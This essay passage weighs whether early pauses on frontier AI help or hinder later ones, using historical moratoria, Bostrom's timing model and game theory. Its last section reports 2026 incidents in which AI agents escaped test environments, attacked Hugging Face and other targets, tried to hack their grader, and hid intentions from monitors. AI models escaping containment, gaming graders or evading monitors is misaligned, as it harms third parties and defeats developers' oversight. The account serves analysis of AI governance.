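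The strongest criticism of Asilomar is that almost all the people making the decisions were scientists who stood to gain if the work resumed. Berg chose the guests, and the organisers kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. Members of Science for the People, an activist group, sent the conference an open letter demanding that the moratorium continue until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy lies more in its model of scientists governing themselves than in any particular rule. If AI companies designed and ended a pause on frontier AI by themselves, they would face the same criticism, and it would be stronger because their financial interest is much larger.

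Asilomar's defenders reply that its narrow agenda made agreement possible. Berg and Baltimore both told Grace that it succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. In 2004, Berg doubted that the model would work for stem cells or genetically modified crops, where the parties disagree about values and have money at stake. He also thought it mattered that the scientists acted before organised opposition could form.

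### Nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Each government announced that it would stop, but no inspectors checked. France was not part of the arrangement and tested its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

The negotiators could not agree on inspections. Other countries can detect an atmospheric test because its fallout drifts across borders, but an underground explosion is easy to mistake for an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to send teams to look at suspicious sites. Soviet leaders worried that these visits would reveal that they had far fewer deliverable weapons than they claimed, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Time's *World test ban chronology* records that the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in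 August 1960, when the Americans were asking for 20, and walked out of the three-power talks in January 1962 after 353 meetings.

The nuclear testing moratorium ended when the Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and it began one or two days later. In October it set off the largest bomb ever exploded. Tests on that scale took months of preparation, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing during the moratorium. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* notes that Congress and the military pressed Kennedy to respond. The United States resumed underground tests in September and atmospheric tests the following spring.

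After the collapse, Kennedy said in a March 1962 broadcast that Americans now knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a failed pause making a leader less willing to repeat it. Yet 17 months later the same three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, so it needed no inspectors on anyone's territory.

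It is doubtful that the moratorium led to the treaty. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits public fear of fallout from the tests that followed the moratorium. If so, the moratorium's failure did more to bring about the treaty than its three years without tests. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also gave Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev a strong reason to seek an agreement. People already feared fallout well before the moratorium began in 1958, because an American test in the Pacific had contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954. The same fear probably brought about both the moratorium and the treaty.

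The talks held during the moratorium helped show which agreement was possible. After both sides had failed for years to agree on inspections, a treaty that avoided the subject was the obvious alternative. But Western governments had already proposed starting with an atmospheric ban before March 1960, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed one again in September 1961. The Soviet Union refused both times. The moratorium may have made it easier to refuse, because while nobody was testing, Soviet leaders already had a ban without inspectors and had little to gain by accepting one with them.

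The treaty also moved nuclear testing underground more than it reduced it. According to the National Security Archive (2003), pressure on both sides to keep testing shaped the terms. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests after 1963. Much less fallout reached the public, but the arms race continued, and no treaty banning all tests has yet come into force.

### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

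Virologists and their funders have paused similar experiments three times since 2012, so their field is the closest thing to a direct test of whether one pause helps the next.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that an escaped virus could cause a deadly pandemic. In January 2012 leading flu researchers from around the world announced a voluntary 60-day pause. A year later, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues wrote in *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* that they had paused to explain the benefits of the work, describe their safety measures and give governments time to review their policies.

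The researchers had promised to explain their experiments but not to reconsider them, which helps explain why the work resumed. The planned 60-day pause lasted just over a year, and WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013) reported that experiments could resume within weeks. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had paid for the work, agreed that it should continue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. The US government soon introduced a special review for proposals to make H5N1 more transmissible. Officials had started work on such rules because of the original experiments, so the pause gave them time but probably didn't cause the review.

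Less than two years later came another pause, this time imposed by the government. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies* links these accidents to the government's decision that October to assess the whole field. Until it had a new policy, the government would not fund experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. The pause initially halted 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, though the NIH later let about half of them continue.

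The government took more than three years to meet its own condition for ending the 2014 freeze on funding gain-of-function research. Consultants wrote a risk assessment of about a thousand pages, and an advisory board held public meetings. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the freeze in December 2017, on the day the health department released a framework for reviewing such research. The Asilomar scientists had settled their differences in seven months, partly because the delay was hurting them. The later freeze hurt a few virologists, but the officials and advisers who had to write the new policy lost nothing by taking their time.

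The framework did little. It applied only to research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funded and that the funding agency had referred for review. According to HHS, only three projects had been reviewed under the framework by 2024. The pause had stopped two of them, and both went ahead after review. Experts had welcomed the framework in 2017, but CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some said it left important questions open, including how to publish dangerous results responsibly.

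Then Covid made the subject more political. Many Americans suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, where scientists had studied bat coronaviruses partly with American money. The virus's origin is still disputed. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement. His order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the replacement was ready. It also ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries where the administration judged oversight inadequate.

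The field paused twice more, although none of its earlier pauses had uncovered a disaster in the making. The 2025 order used the same method as the 2014 decision, cutting off money until officials had written a policy. But each pause followed a new scare, and suspicion around Covid would probably have produced the 2025 order even without the 2014 pause. If the first two pauses contributed, it may have been by leaving behind rules too weak to reassure anyone. Coordination did not grow much from one pause to the next. Even the 2025 order could cut off only American money, and scientists elsewhere could carry on with their own governments' support.

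### Heritable genome editing

Calls for a moratorium on editing human embryos had wide support, but there was nobody to enforce one. In March 2015, as the cheap editing tool CRISPR spread through laboratories, one group of scientists called in *Nature* for a voluntary halt even to research on altering inheritable DNA. A week later, a group that included Berg and Baltimore published a narrower appeal in *Science*, asking researchers not to use the method to create a pregnancy. At the summit that December, the organisers declared that creating such a pregnancy would be irresponsible until the method was safe and society broadly agreed.

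In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born the next year. Most scientists had kept to the restraint that the 2015 statements asked for, but one of them could break it in secret with ordinary laboratory equipment and a few willing couples. In support of his plans, he cited a 2017 report in which the American academies said that clinical trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions.

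In March 2019 Berg and 17 others, from seven countries, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on births from edited embryos. Each government would pledge to allow none for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then decide for itself whether to permit them, under conditions that included public notice and debate. Several prominent scientists did not sign, including Baltimore and Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors. Governments never adopted the pledge. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime and the World Health Organization published guidance on governing the technology.

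The births explain the new Chinese law better than the calls for a moratorium do. Many countries had banned heritable editing long before 2015, for reasons unrelated to CRISPR. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited it. The 2015 statements still had some value, because they made the scientific community's position clear before He Jiankui acted, so he could not plausibly claim that his colleagues approved. Ignoring the first appeal did not prevent later ones, and in May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

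### What carries over to frontier AI

The nuclear case resembles frontier AI most closely in how few participants it involved. Three governments could stop almost all the testing in the world, and a handful of companies in two countries train the most capable models. Both activities need expensive equipment that is hard to hide, so a lone researcher could not train a frontier model in secret the way He Jiankui edited human embryos.

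Biologists followed the 1976 guidelines partly because they would otherwise lose their NIH grants. Private investors fund frontier AI, so a government would have to rely on law or on control of scarce chips. Biologists observed the 1974 moratorium without any such enforcement, but their field was small and its members knew each other. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary consensus harder to reach now.

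Hardly any companies were involved in the research when Berg's committee called for a halt. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the first major company to use it, Genentech, opened in 1976. Berg believes that the prospect of commercial products later helped to end political interest in banning the research. AI companies already have products, investors and lobbyists, so a pause would meet organised opposition from the start. But companies sometimes follow rules well. Grace found that biotechnology firms, which had no legal duty to obey the NIH guidelines, followed them more strictly than most universities did, because they had money for safety and much to lose from an accident.

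Verification is a more serious difference. The 1963 treaty banned only the tests that other countries could detect from a distance, which left out underground tests. Training a model produces no fallout, so it is more like an underground test, and a pause would need the kind of inspections that negotiators in Geneva failed to agree on. Universal compliance with the 1974 moratorium is also certain only among laboratories that published their work. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar around the time their government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret programme that later used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

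The biologists also had the advantage of starting with strict rules and expecting, correctly, that the risks would look smaller as they learned more. AI developers are trying to make each model more capable than the last, so their rules may need to become stricter over time. It is much easier to get companies to accept a rule that will probably loosen than one that may tighten.

A halt can also prevent researchers from learning whether it was necessary. Fredrickson notes that the Asilomar scientists would eventually have to run the experiments they feared to answer their questions. A pause on training would create the same problem for questions about larger models, though researchers could still study existing ones. The biologists dealt with this problem by allowing the work in stages, with stronger safeguards where they suspected greater risk.

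### The moratoria that people remember

These five cases are a poor sample because they were chosen for their fame. One speaker told Michigan Public (2025), for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, that the meeting had become "legendary". People invoke it for many different purposes, and the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI there in 2017. People who want scientists to restrain themselves naturally cite the case where it worked. Many other calls for a halt have left little trace. In 2003 the campaign group ETC asked governments to stop the commercial production of new nanomaterials, and they did not.

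The choice of cases could bias the results in either direction. A moratorium that quietly solved its problem may be as forgotten as one that everybody ignored, while an embarrassing collapse, such as the Soviet resumption of nuclear testing in 1961, is remembered. A better test would include every serious proposal for a moratorium, even those that failed, and compare the outcomes with those in similar fields where nobody paused. A success rate calculated from five hand-picked cases, four of them from one branch of science, would be meaningless.

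Whether a moratorium appears to have helped or hurt later agreements can also depend on when it is judged. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same, but the Americans kept testing and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. That spring, the episode would have looked like proof that unilateral pauses fail. Gorbachev declared another moratorium in October 1991, Congress imposed an American one a year later, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996. The end of the Cold War explains most of that change, but the failure of the first moratorium evidently had not ruled out a second.

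## Whether an early pause uses up the chance of a later one

Gorbachev could risk a second moratorium because a year and a half without nuclear tests had not left the Soviet Union defenceless. An AI company may not recover so easily. If rivals overtake it during a three-month pause, it will have no lead to give up when a more dangerous model arrives. Some people who fear AI therefore want to wait to pause until models are dangerous, or capable enough to speed up safety research. They think the ability to pause is limited because pausing uses up a lead over rivals, political goodwill, investors' patience and the public's tolerance. Grace and others think pausing once makes it easier to pause again, because the first pause leaves tools and experience behind.

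### Why a later pause might be worth more

The most detailed case for pausing late comes from a philosopher known for his early work on AI risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Launching sooner gives safety researchers less time, but while everyone waits, people die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. Let *x* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If *h*₀ is the yearly death rate before a successful launch and *h*₁ the much lower rate after it, people alive today can expect the longest lives with a delay of

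*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*x*(*h*₀ + *r*) / (*h*₀ − *h*₁)],

or no delay if the result is negative. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about seven years. If it removes nine-tenths each year, the best delay is under two years, because researchers soon finish the job. If it removes only 1%, the best choice is to launch at once, since waiting achieves almost nothing.

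Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. He expects it to jump when developers first have a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability at most kinds of mental work, because they can test the real system and use it to help with the research. He assumes weeks or months of very fast progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and diminishing returns after that. He sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": in many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years once developers have such a system, and in some, it is also better to hurry until then.

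The jump is a reasonable assumption, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it. AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Bostrom's model also counts only the interests of people alive today. Counting the generations that extinction would prevent would favor accepting longer delays. Olle Häggström, who signed the 2023 letter, attacks the paper in *Full speed ahead* as an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

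An early pause may not prevent a later one, so it might waste nothing even if a month of pausing is worth more later. Bostrom's equations don't connect the two pauses. Suppose a late pause would reduce the risk five times as much as an early one. The early pause would still be worth having unless it lowered the chance of the late one by more than 20 percentage points. Bostrom thinks it could lower that chance. The first way he lists that a pause could backfire is by coming too early, so that people conclude it was pointless and become less willing to pause when it would help.

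### What a pause spends and what it renews

A company's lead over its rivals best fits the idea of a limited stock that a pause uses up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company three months ahead would lose about half its lead in a six-week delay, and resuming work would not restore it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic by Tech Trenches, cites an earlier example. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

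But a company that saves its lead for an emergency may lose it first, because a rival may catch up through a better idea, more chips or a stolen model. Restraint might also win back a little of the lead, since a company that pauses may work faster afterwards if good researchers prefer to work there. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's claim that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. That is the company's own account, and I know of no attempt to compare the hiring benefit with the months lost to a pause.

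Political goodwill is even harder to save. The 2023 letter led to hearings and draft bills, but no company paused. By 2025 the US government had turned against AI safety rules anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) still saw little progress on safety at the federal level. Over the next few months, Anthropic revealed that Mythos could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked other companies. By that summer, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described "a historic tipping point" in support for slowing AI. Goodwill seems to depend more on events like these disclosures than on how much of it anyone has already used.

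A pause can waste goodwill or add to it, depending on how governments impose it. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, guessed that a US law banning training runs beyond the current frontier with broad public support would probably be good, even without international enforcement, because it would show the world how serious the threat was. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it, enforcement was patchy, and work on chips and algorithms continued. He had little confidence in either guess. Karnofsky, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

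Investors' patience has barely been tested so far. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the newly listed shares that day, and that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a business risk in its October share filing. The rise therefore shows only that the delay didn't frighten investors much, not that they liked it. A long pause across the industry would be different because roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI, by Axios's estimate. Sales of existing models could renew investors' patience, but only while investors expect better models to follow.

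The public's tolerance for a pause also depends on its length. Most people would hardly notice a short pause on training, but one long enough to bring down share prices would shrink their savings, and Bostrom fears that a recession would make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. A short pause could make the public more tolerant of a later one. If AI companies predict economic ruin and six months pass without it, they too will have raised a false alarm, and voters may pay less attention the next time the companies predict disaster.

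### The prisoner's dilemma

An early pause is most likely to use up a lead when rivals don't join it, and they have a strong reason not to. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows invented payoffs for one company; higher numbers are better.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

The company gets one point more by continuing than by pausing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

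A federal law could solve this problem among American companies, but no court can solve it between the United States and China. In 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause," because "the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A Chinese official could likewise refuse to pause because the Americans won't.

Rivals who face the same choice again and again can sometimes cooperate without a court, because each can answer cheating by refusing to pause in future. Suppose that one betrayal ends cooperation for good, and that each side gives the next round a weight of *δ* compared with this one. They can then sustain a joint pause if

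*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*),

where *T* is the payoff for continuing alone, *R* for pausing together and *P* for both continuing. With the numbers in the table, *δ* has to be at least one-third. If continuing alone were worth 5 instead of 4, it would have to be at least one-half.

Automated AI research would probably make continuing alone more tempting, because a lead of a few months could decide the race. It would also leave fewer chances to punish cheating later. This is a reason to start cooperating early. But greater danger could also make cooperation easier. If both governments came to believe that winning the race might kill their own people, they would prefer pausing together to continuing alone. Each would then want to pause as long as it trusted the other to do so, and inspections could provide that trust.

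### A bad pause

A company that pauses alone and early gets the worst payoff in the table and can't yet show that it avoided much danger. One commenter under Grace's post called this a "bad" pause. China might catch up, and powerful interests could say, probably rightly, that the pause had done little to reduce immediate risk. The commenter thought this could make a later pause less likely, but gave an early pause about a 50-50 chance of helping rather than hurting.

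A bad pause can also change who builds AI. Karnofsky worried that under rules with many loopholes, the people most concerned about safety would leave the field while the least concerned raced ahead. Opponents of a second pause could then cite the leading company's lost lead and the worse behaviour of the companies that replaced it.

The objection is weaker when the company that pauses has a clear lead and resumes before losing it. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is strong enough, the competitor might agree to stop too. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead now, and a company that misjudges its lead may find out only when a rival releases a better model. Anthropic took some of this risk in November, since its rivals did not stop when it did.

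### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Saving a pause for later works only if somebody then agrees to pause. Anthropic used to promise that it would. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell too far behind.

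Anthropic withdrew the pledge on 24 February 2026. In its new policy, it argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

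Anthropic had two reasons besides competition. It had hoped that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory study gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that newer models come out before they end. Anthropic also doubted that a company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

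Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises that depend on what its rivals do. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match one of its highly capable models, it will delay development as needed to make a strong case that the model is safe, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such a case, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. The first promise follows the limited-stock argument, since Anthropic will pause only while it believes it has a significant lead.

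The withdrawal is evidence against saving a pause for later. Anthropic, the company best known for promising a future pause, gave up the promise under competition, and competition will probably be fiercer when models are more dangerous. Waiting until models are clearly dangerous also works only if there is a clear moment, and Anthropic did not find one. Bostrom compares a similar problem with postponement to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. He worries that people will keep putting off the launch of superintelligence, but a company could put off a planned pause in the same way.

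The less demanding parts of the old policy did influence others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require companies to publish such frameworks. In 2023 Karnofsky hoped that these policies would create wide agreement that some conditions would justify a pause. Companies and lawmakers have since agreed much more about publishing safety plans than about when to stop. Yet nine months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, it did delay pretraining, so it was still willing to pause without the pledge.

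### When every rival stops

The limited-stock argument is much weaker for an international pause that inspectors can verify. If every frontier developer stops for the same six months, none falls behind the others. Another commenter under Grace's post made this point, saying they knew of nobody who thought an international pause was feasible but could last only a few months. People who say "we can only pause for a few months" usually mean a pause by one company or country whose rivals are a few months behind.

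Bostrom thinks a limited pause might be possible even between close competitors. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to arrive, neither could safely stop alone. They might still agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres were idle.

Even a global pause could use up goodwill and public tolerance, because it would bring accusations of cheating and complaints about lost growth. It would also reduce investors' profits, though companies would not lose them to competitors. Bostrom is more concerned that a tightly enforced global ban might become permanent, since development could not continue anywhere.

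### Computing power and methods that build up

Even if everyone joins a pause, factories may keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better ways to train models. Developers could then use all of these gains at once when the pause ends. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that each year the computing power available for one training run doubles and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective. The first run after a six-month pause could be about 2.4 times as powerful as the largest one possible when the pause began. After a two-year pause, it could be 36 times as powerful.

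Without a pause, developers would have had as much computing power by the same date, or more, because the profits from better models would have paid for more chips. The danger is a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Developers would skip the intermediate models, which could have let researchers find problems and governments adapt. Bostrom adds that a very long pause might last until dangerous models could run on ordinary consumer hardware, when no government could control them.

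A jump like this would make later coordination harder by leaving governments less time to agree on a second pause. Karnofsky feared that restarting after a partial pause might bring extraordinarily fast progress and a more intense international race. He thought one possible trigger was a feeling that the pause's supporters had "cried wolf". A frightening jump might also increase public support for stopping again, but by then the new models would already exist.

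How much builds up during a pause depends on what the pause covers. Anthropic's delay lets its smaller-scale research continue, so it will have some better methods to use in January, but six weeks is too short for a large build-up. A longer pause could also limit the production of training chips, as the hardwired plan would, or end gradually. Karnofsky's ideal was to scale up a little whenever the catastrophic risk of doing so was negligible, and to pause again before it stopped being negligible. He thought this might plausibly go on for decades. Such small steps would prevent a sudden jump, but governments would have to agree to pause many times.

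### How likely success has to be

A simple calculation shows when these effects would favour an early pause. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a visibly successful pause raises the chance of later coordination by *G* = 15 percentage points, that a pause without visible results lowers it by *L* = 20 points, and that the machinery built for the pause adds *M* = 5 points either way. If *s* is the chance of visible success, the expected change is

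*sG* − (1 − *s*)*L* + *M*.

This is positive when

*s* > (*L* − *M*) / (*G* + *L*) = (20 − 5) / (15 + 20),

or about 43%. An early pause then helps later coordination on balance if its chance of visible success is higher than that. The table shows how the break-even chance moves when one number is halved or doubled and the others stay the same.

| Number changed | Break-even if halved | Break-even if doubled |
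|---|---|---|
| Gain from visible success (15 points) | 55% | 30% |
| Loss from a pause without visible results (20 points) | 20% | 64% |
| Machinery (5 points) | 50% | 29% |

The value of the machinery a pause leaves depends mostly on the kind of pause. A company that pauses alone may leave none, which raises the break-even chance to 57%. If its rivals also exploit the pause, and this lowers the chance of later coordination by another five points whatever else happens, the break-even chance rises to 71%. A verified international pause could leave inspectors and chip registers that raise the chance of later coordination by 10 points or more, but only if governments would not have set them up anyway. At 20 points, the machinery would offset the whole loss, so even a pause without visible results would do no harm.

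There is some evidence about the gain from a visibly successful pause, mainly from the recombinant DNA moratorium, though scientists might have agreed on similar safety rules without it. An AI pause also needs the cooperation of companies and states, which have much more to lose than those scientists did. The 15-point gain is a guess, and the true figure could be much lower.

The loss from a pause without visible results is the estimate least constrained by the evidence, and changing it moves the break-even chance the most. The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Covid restrictions support opposite conclusions, the tornado studies disagree about false alarms, and the 2023 letter did not stop anyone's work. No case shows what happens after a costly pause on frontier AI ends without visible results, so a loss of 5 points and a loss of 40 points are both defensible.

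A failed early pause cannot reduce the chance of later coordination below zero. If that chance is only 10% without an early pause, a failed pause can lower it by at most 10 percentage points, even after counting the machinery. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even chance is then no higher than 33%. People who think later coordination is unlikely therefore have less reason to hold off on an early pause to protect it.

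## What the company pauses of 2026 have shown so far

Until the summer of 2026, researchers had no costly pause on frontier AI to study, so the numbers in that calculation had to be guesses. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have each briefly paused part of their work twice. Three of the four pauses followed incidents in which AI models got past limits their developers had set. Most public information about the pauses comes from the two companies, and outsiders have been able to check only some of it.

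### The incidents that came first

In mid-July, an AI agent based on two OpenAI models left OpenAI's closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" scoring them.

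At the end of July, Anthropic also reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, because hacking was what the testers wanted to measure, and that a mistake in an outside contractor's test environment gave them internet access. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

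Nobody was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage from the Hugging Face attack minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable and no better behaved could take over much of the internet's hardware and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People can dispute that forecast, but the break-ins had already happened, so the companies that paused in August did not have to persuade anyone that something was wrong.

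### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI began by slowing development of one model, the then unreleased Astra. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration of its plans.

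On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader pause, saying it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that this run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. Meanwhile, smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

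The main stated result was better containment. OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and built a system to alert staff within 30 minutes when a model behaves suspiciously. The new monitoring needs 20% more computing power. It also has a known weakness, because OpenAI's 2025 research found that a model can learn to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning when it detects that it is being monitored.

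OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost". Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power, an estimate that excludes the lost training time. The size of the loss matters for the signalling argument, since a rival learns something from a pause only if it can tell roughly how much the company gave up.

### A pause that nobody noticed

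The day after OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work too. It had stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks after the incidents, it had also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that most of this training had resumed by the time of Anthropic's disclosure, though some high-risk environments were still paused.

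The dates suggest that this pause was under way, or had only just ended, when Anthropic was explaining why it did not need one like OpenAI's. The pause and the explanation may be compatible, because Anthropic had stopped only some training environments. But outsiders evidently could not tell that Anthropic had stopped part of its training. An unnoticed pause sets no precedent until the company reveals it, and even then outsiders have to rely on the company's account of when it started and what it covered.

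Companies kept releasing new models throughout the pauses. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong post from the time, notes that Anthropic had just released Fable 5.1 and that OpenAI was about to release Astra. According to the post, Fable 5.1 had probably finished training some time before, so releasing it did not contradict the pause. But someone judging by release dates alone would have concluded that both companies were working at full speed.

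### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, just over three weeks after restarting its largest run, OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped both training and internal use of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

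OpenAI used the pause to test its own defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had repaired these weaknesses before training resumed. It also said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

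One of the flaws was in Brotli, a tool that compresses data for much of the web. An attacker could have used the flaw to run code on other people's servers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that programmers had corrected the error in Brotli's source code in February, without knowing that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

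The Brotli repair is the easiest result of the four pauses so far for outsiders to confirm, because anyone can read the public record of the flaw and install the new version. OpenAI's other repairs are harder to judge. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety evaluators, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

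The second pause also casts doubt on the value of the first. OpenAI tightened its network controls in August, but a model still got onto the internet in September. A critic could fairly say that two weeks of lost training achieved very little. OpenAI's defenders could fairly answer that the company noticed the problem and stopped sooner the second time, and that no serious attack followed.

### Anthropic's delay

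Anthropic's second pause began in November. Amodei (2026) announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, while still rejecting any general halt to AI development. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says Anthropic decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" before training its next generation of models. He adds that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had happened prompted the decision. Rojas notes that the delay does not affect the Claude models customers already use.

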